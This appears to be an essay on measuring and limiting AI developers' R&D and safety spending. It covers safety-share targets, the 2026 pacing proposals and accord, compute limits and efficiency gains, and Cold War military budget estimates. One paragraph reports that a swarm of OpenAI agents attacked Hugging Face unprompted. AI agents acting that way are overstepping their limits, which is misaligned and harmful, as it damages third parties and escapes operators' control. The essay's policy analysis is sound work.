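Mowshowitz also worries that a developer determined to game a risk report could do so without much difficulty. Financial totals are harder to game because the recipient of each payment keeps its own accounts. There is no second record of how spending was split by purpose, so an inspector would need the software logs showing which jobs ran on which chips.

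### A minimum share for safety

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, urged major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. It did not explain how an auditor would measure that share of spending.

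OpenAI had already made a smaller promise in terms of compute. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024, less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing unnamed people, reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

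OpenAI published no account that could settle the matter, and the pledge would have been hard to audit anyway. "Secured" could mean chips already running or capacity on order. The words "to date" also fixed the base in July 2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If the base was roughly 0.2 gigawatts, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the safety team 40 megawatts, or about 2% of the capacity it had two years later.

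A share of the current budget would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safety. The following invented figures are for a developer with a research budget of $9 billion.

| Work | Cost | Share of budget, counting this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $0.4 billion | 4% |
| Research on models that deceive or evade control | $0.5 billion | 10% |
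| Training models to refuse harmful requests | $0.6 billion | 17% |
| Protecting models from theft | $0.7 billion | 24% |
| Making models follow instructions reliably | $1.4 billion | 40% |

The developer meets the one-third target only if the last row counts. Reliable instruction-following does make a model safer, but customers also pay for it, and the developer would work on it without any target. The narrow exemption in the previous section, for work that only reduces risks to society, would exclude it. That definition is usefully strict, but it would also exclude research that makes models both safer and more useful, which may include some of the most valuable work.

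Companies relabel costs when a threshold rewards them for it. China once offered large tax cuts to firms whose R&D passed a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated from tax records that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the R&D those firms reported. A minimum for safety spending would reward the same behaviour. Project descriptions and an outside auditor would limit relabelling, though an auditor can more easily show that money went to a team than that the team worked on safety.

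Even if a developer accurately reports the share of its research budget spent on safety, that share doesn't limit how fast its other research grows. A developer that doubled its research budget from $9 billion to $18 billion and kept spending a third of it on safety would raise its spending on other research from $6 billion to $12 billion.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

Slowing AI development became a mainstream subject in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

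"Pacing" is a looser term than "limiting". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. A government could do that without restricting any developer's budget. The letter asks for technical and governance tools to be developed, but does not set a limit for those tools to enforce.

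Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI progress had sped up since the summer because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

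On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

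None of these proposals includes spending checks. The letter calls for tools, Amodei's evaluators verify safety practices, and the accord's auditors assess whether a company's monitoring works. Those auditors have no duty to examine the company's budget, so the word "audit" in the accord could easily mislead a reader.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved closer to a measurable limit, though one measured in days rather than spending. The essay lists five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier work on future models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90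 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The same account quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that the plan depends entirely on a trustworthy regulator and that the leading companies would end up writing its rules.

A waiting period is simpler to check than a budget, since an evaluator needs only the date when training ended and a record of what the model did afterwards. It also doesn't limit how much a developer spends in the meantime. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. At its third-quarter rate, the company pays about $4.5 billion for compute in six weeks, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the machines. The delay may be a sacrifice, but an outsider who looked only at the company's spending wouldn't notice it.

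Anthropic is unlikely to cut its research budget alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a statement that pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, has to apply to the whole industry, and that the business depends on AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin, including one about the company's heavy use of compute to accelerate AI research. Competitors that agree to a joint limit on research could be accused of breaking competition law, and Amodei calls some forms of coordination legally challenging without government support.

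### What a limit would restrict

A dollar limit would be the easiest to write and probably the worst. The jump in chip rental prices in early 2026 would have cut the computing a developer could buy on a fixed budget by almost a quarter, for reasons unrelated to safety. The same limit would loosen when prices fall. A limit on compute avoids that problem, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, which is a larger problem.

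*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer whose compute never grew could train as if it had 2.8 times as much after one year and 23 times as much after three. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 5.3 times, to 14 months, which corresponds to 1.8 times.

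This objection is strong against a budget freeze meant to stop capability growth, but weaker against a limit meant to slow it. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Combined with a 2.8-fold efficiency gain, that growth would multiply its effective compute by about 11 in a year (ignoring changes in chip prices), compared with 2.8 if its compute stayed fixed.

Regulators could also lower the limit as efficiency improves. The EU's AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware among the reasons for changing its thresholds, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. To fully offset an eight-month halving time, a limit would have to fall by about 65% every year. Developers and their investors seem unlikely to accept that for long.

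If a limit applied only to final training runs, a developer could use the rest of its compute for experiments and find more efficient methods. A limit on all R&D compute would restrict those experiments too, and so should slow the efficiency gains that weaken the limit, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers, or AI agents working for them, may be able to find many of the improvements in small experiments that a limit would barely affect.

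Changes in how developers build models make this worse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow progress through scarce resources as long as that progress came mainly from ever larger pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training on text. The amount of compute used also roughly predicted a model's capability. As other methods contribute more, a compute figure still shows how much a developer is doing but is less useful for predicting how capable the model will be.

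A limit on R&D compute would also be hard for outsiders to check, because developers use chips for serving customers as well as for research. Suppose a developer rents $16 billion of compute a year, uses $10 billion of it for research, and accepts a research limit of $8 billion. It could comply by moving $2 billion of machines to serving customers, or appear to comply by relabelling $2 billion of research, and the invoices would be the same in both cases. A limit on the developer's whole fleet would remove the incentive to relabel, but it would be more expensive for a developer with long contracts, which would have to pay for many of its machines even if they stood idle.

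### Lessons from military budgets

Governments have tried for decades to compare and limit spending that their rivals would prefer to hide. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the best-known estimates of military expenditure. It counts spending by purpose, so its totals include money for the armed forces from any ministry or fund. For instance, a former Chilean law set aside a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue for buying weapons, outside the defence budget, and SIPRI counted that money as military spending. Under the same rule, a total for frontier AI would include a state fund's payments for a developer's training compute.

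SIPRI's figures also show how much such additions depend on judgment. For China, SIPRI adds estimates for items outside the official defence budget, such as the paramilitary police and some military research. When Nan Tian and Fei Su re-examined those items for SIPRI in 2021, the estimate for 2019 fell from $261 billion to $240 billion, although China's forces had not shrunk.

The CIA had even less information about the Soviet Union, whose published defence budget was close to useless. It counted what it could see (missiles, ships, aircraft, divisions) and multiplied each by an estimated price. Epoch AI uses much the same method when it counts chips and prices them. The CIA's counts held up fairly well, but its prices were less reliable. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because it had learned that Soviet factories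 were less efficient than it had assumed, not because it had found more forces.

The CIA estimated what Soviet forces would cost in the United States by pricing conscripts at American military pay, so a pay rise for American soldiers increased estimated Soviet spending. An analyst who prices Chinese AI researchers at Californian salaries would make the same mistake. The CIA also considered military research one of the least certain parts of its estimate, since laboratories produce little that can be counted in satellite images. AI research is easier to estimate in this respect because it needs so many chips, which can be counted.

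A government can hide much of its spending for years. The Soviet Union reported defence spending of about 20 billion roubles a year until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion. An agreement that relied on the published figure to limit Soviet defence spending would have failed.

The United Nations tried to develop comparable spending figures to support limits on military budgets. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give a tenth of the savings to poorer countries. Western governments first wanted comparable figures and a way to verify them, while the Soviet Union regarded the demand for data as an excuse for delay. UN experts spent years on definitions and price comparisons, and in 1980 the General Assembly introduced a standard form for states to report their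 military spending.

The form remained in use, but the cuts never happened. Reporting was voluntary, and most Soviet allies stayed out during the 1980s. The number of states that reported rose to around 80 in the early 2000s and later fell. A voluntary AI spending report between rival governments might have similarly modest success. It could create common definitions and a habit of disclosure, but it probably couldn't support a limit on its own.

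The arms agreements that did hold in those years limited things that could be counted. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could check by satellite, but let both sides spend as much as they liked on improving the missiles. Both sides spent money on those improvements, which parallels the efficiency objection.

A limit on AI development between the United States and China would face the same choice. Amodei treats verification as a serious difficulty in his third step, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake the United States. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to draft guidelines and prepare verification measures. Budgets would be a poor basis for those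 measures. About half of China's estimated computing power comes from smuggled and rented chips, so even accurate budgets from every Chinese ministry could leave out much of what Chinese developers use. Chips and power stations are harder to hide than spending, and a published budget is most useful as a reason to count them.
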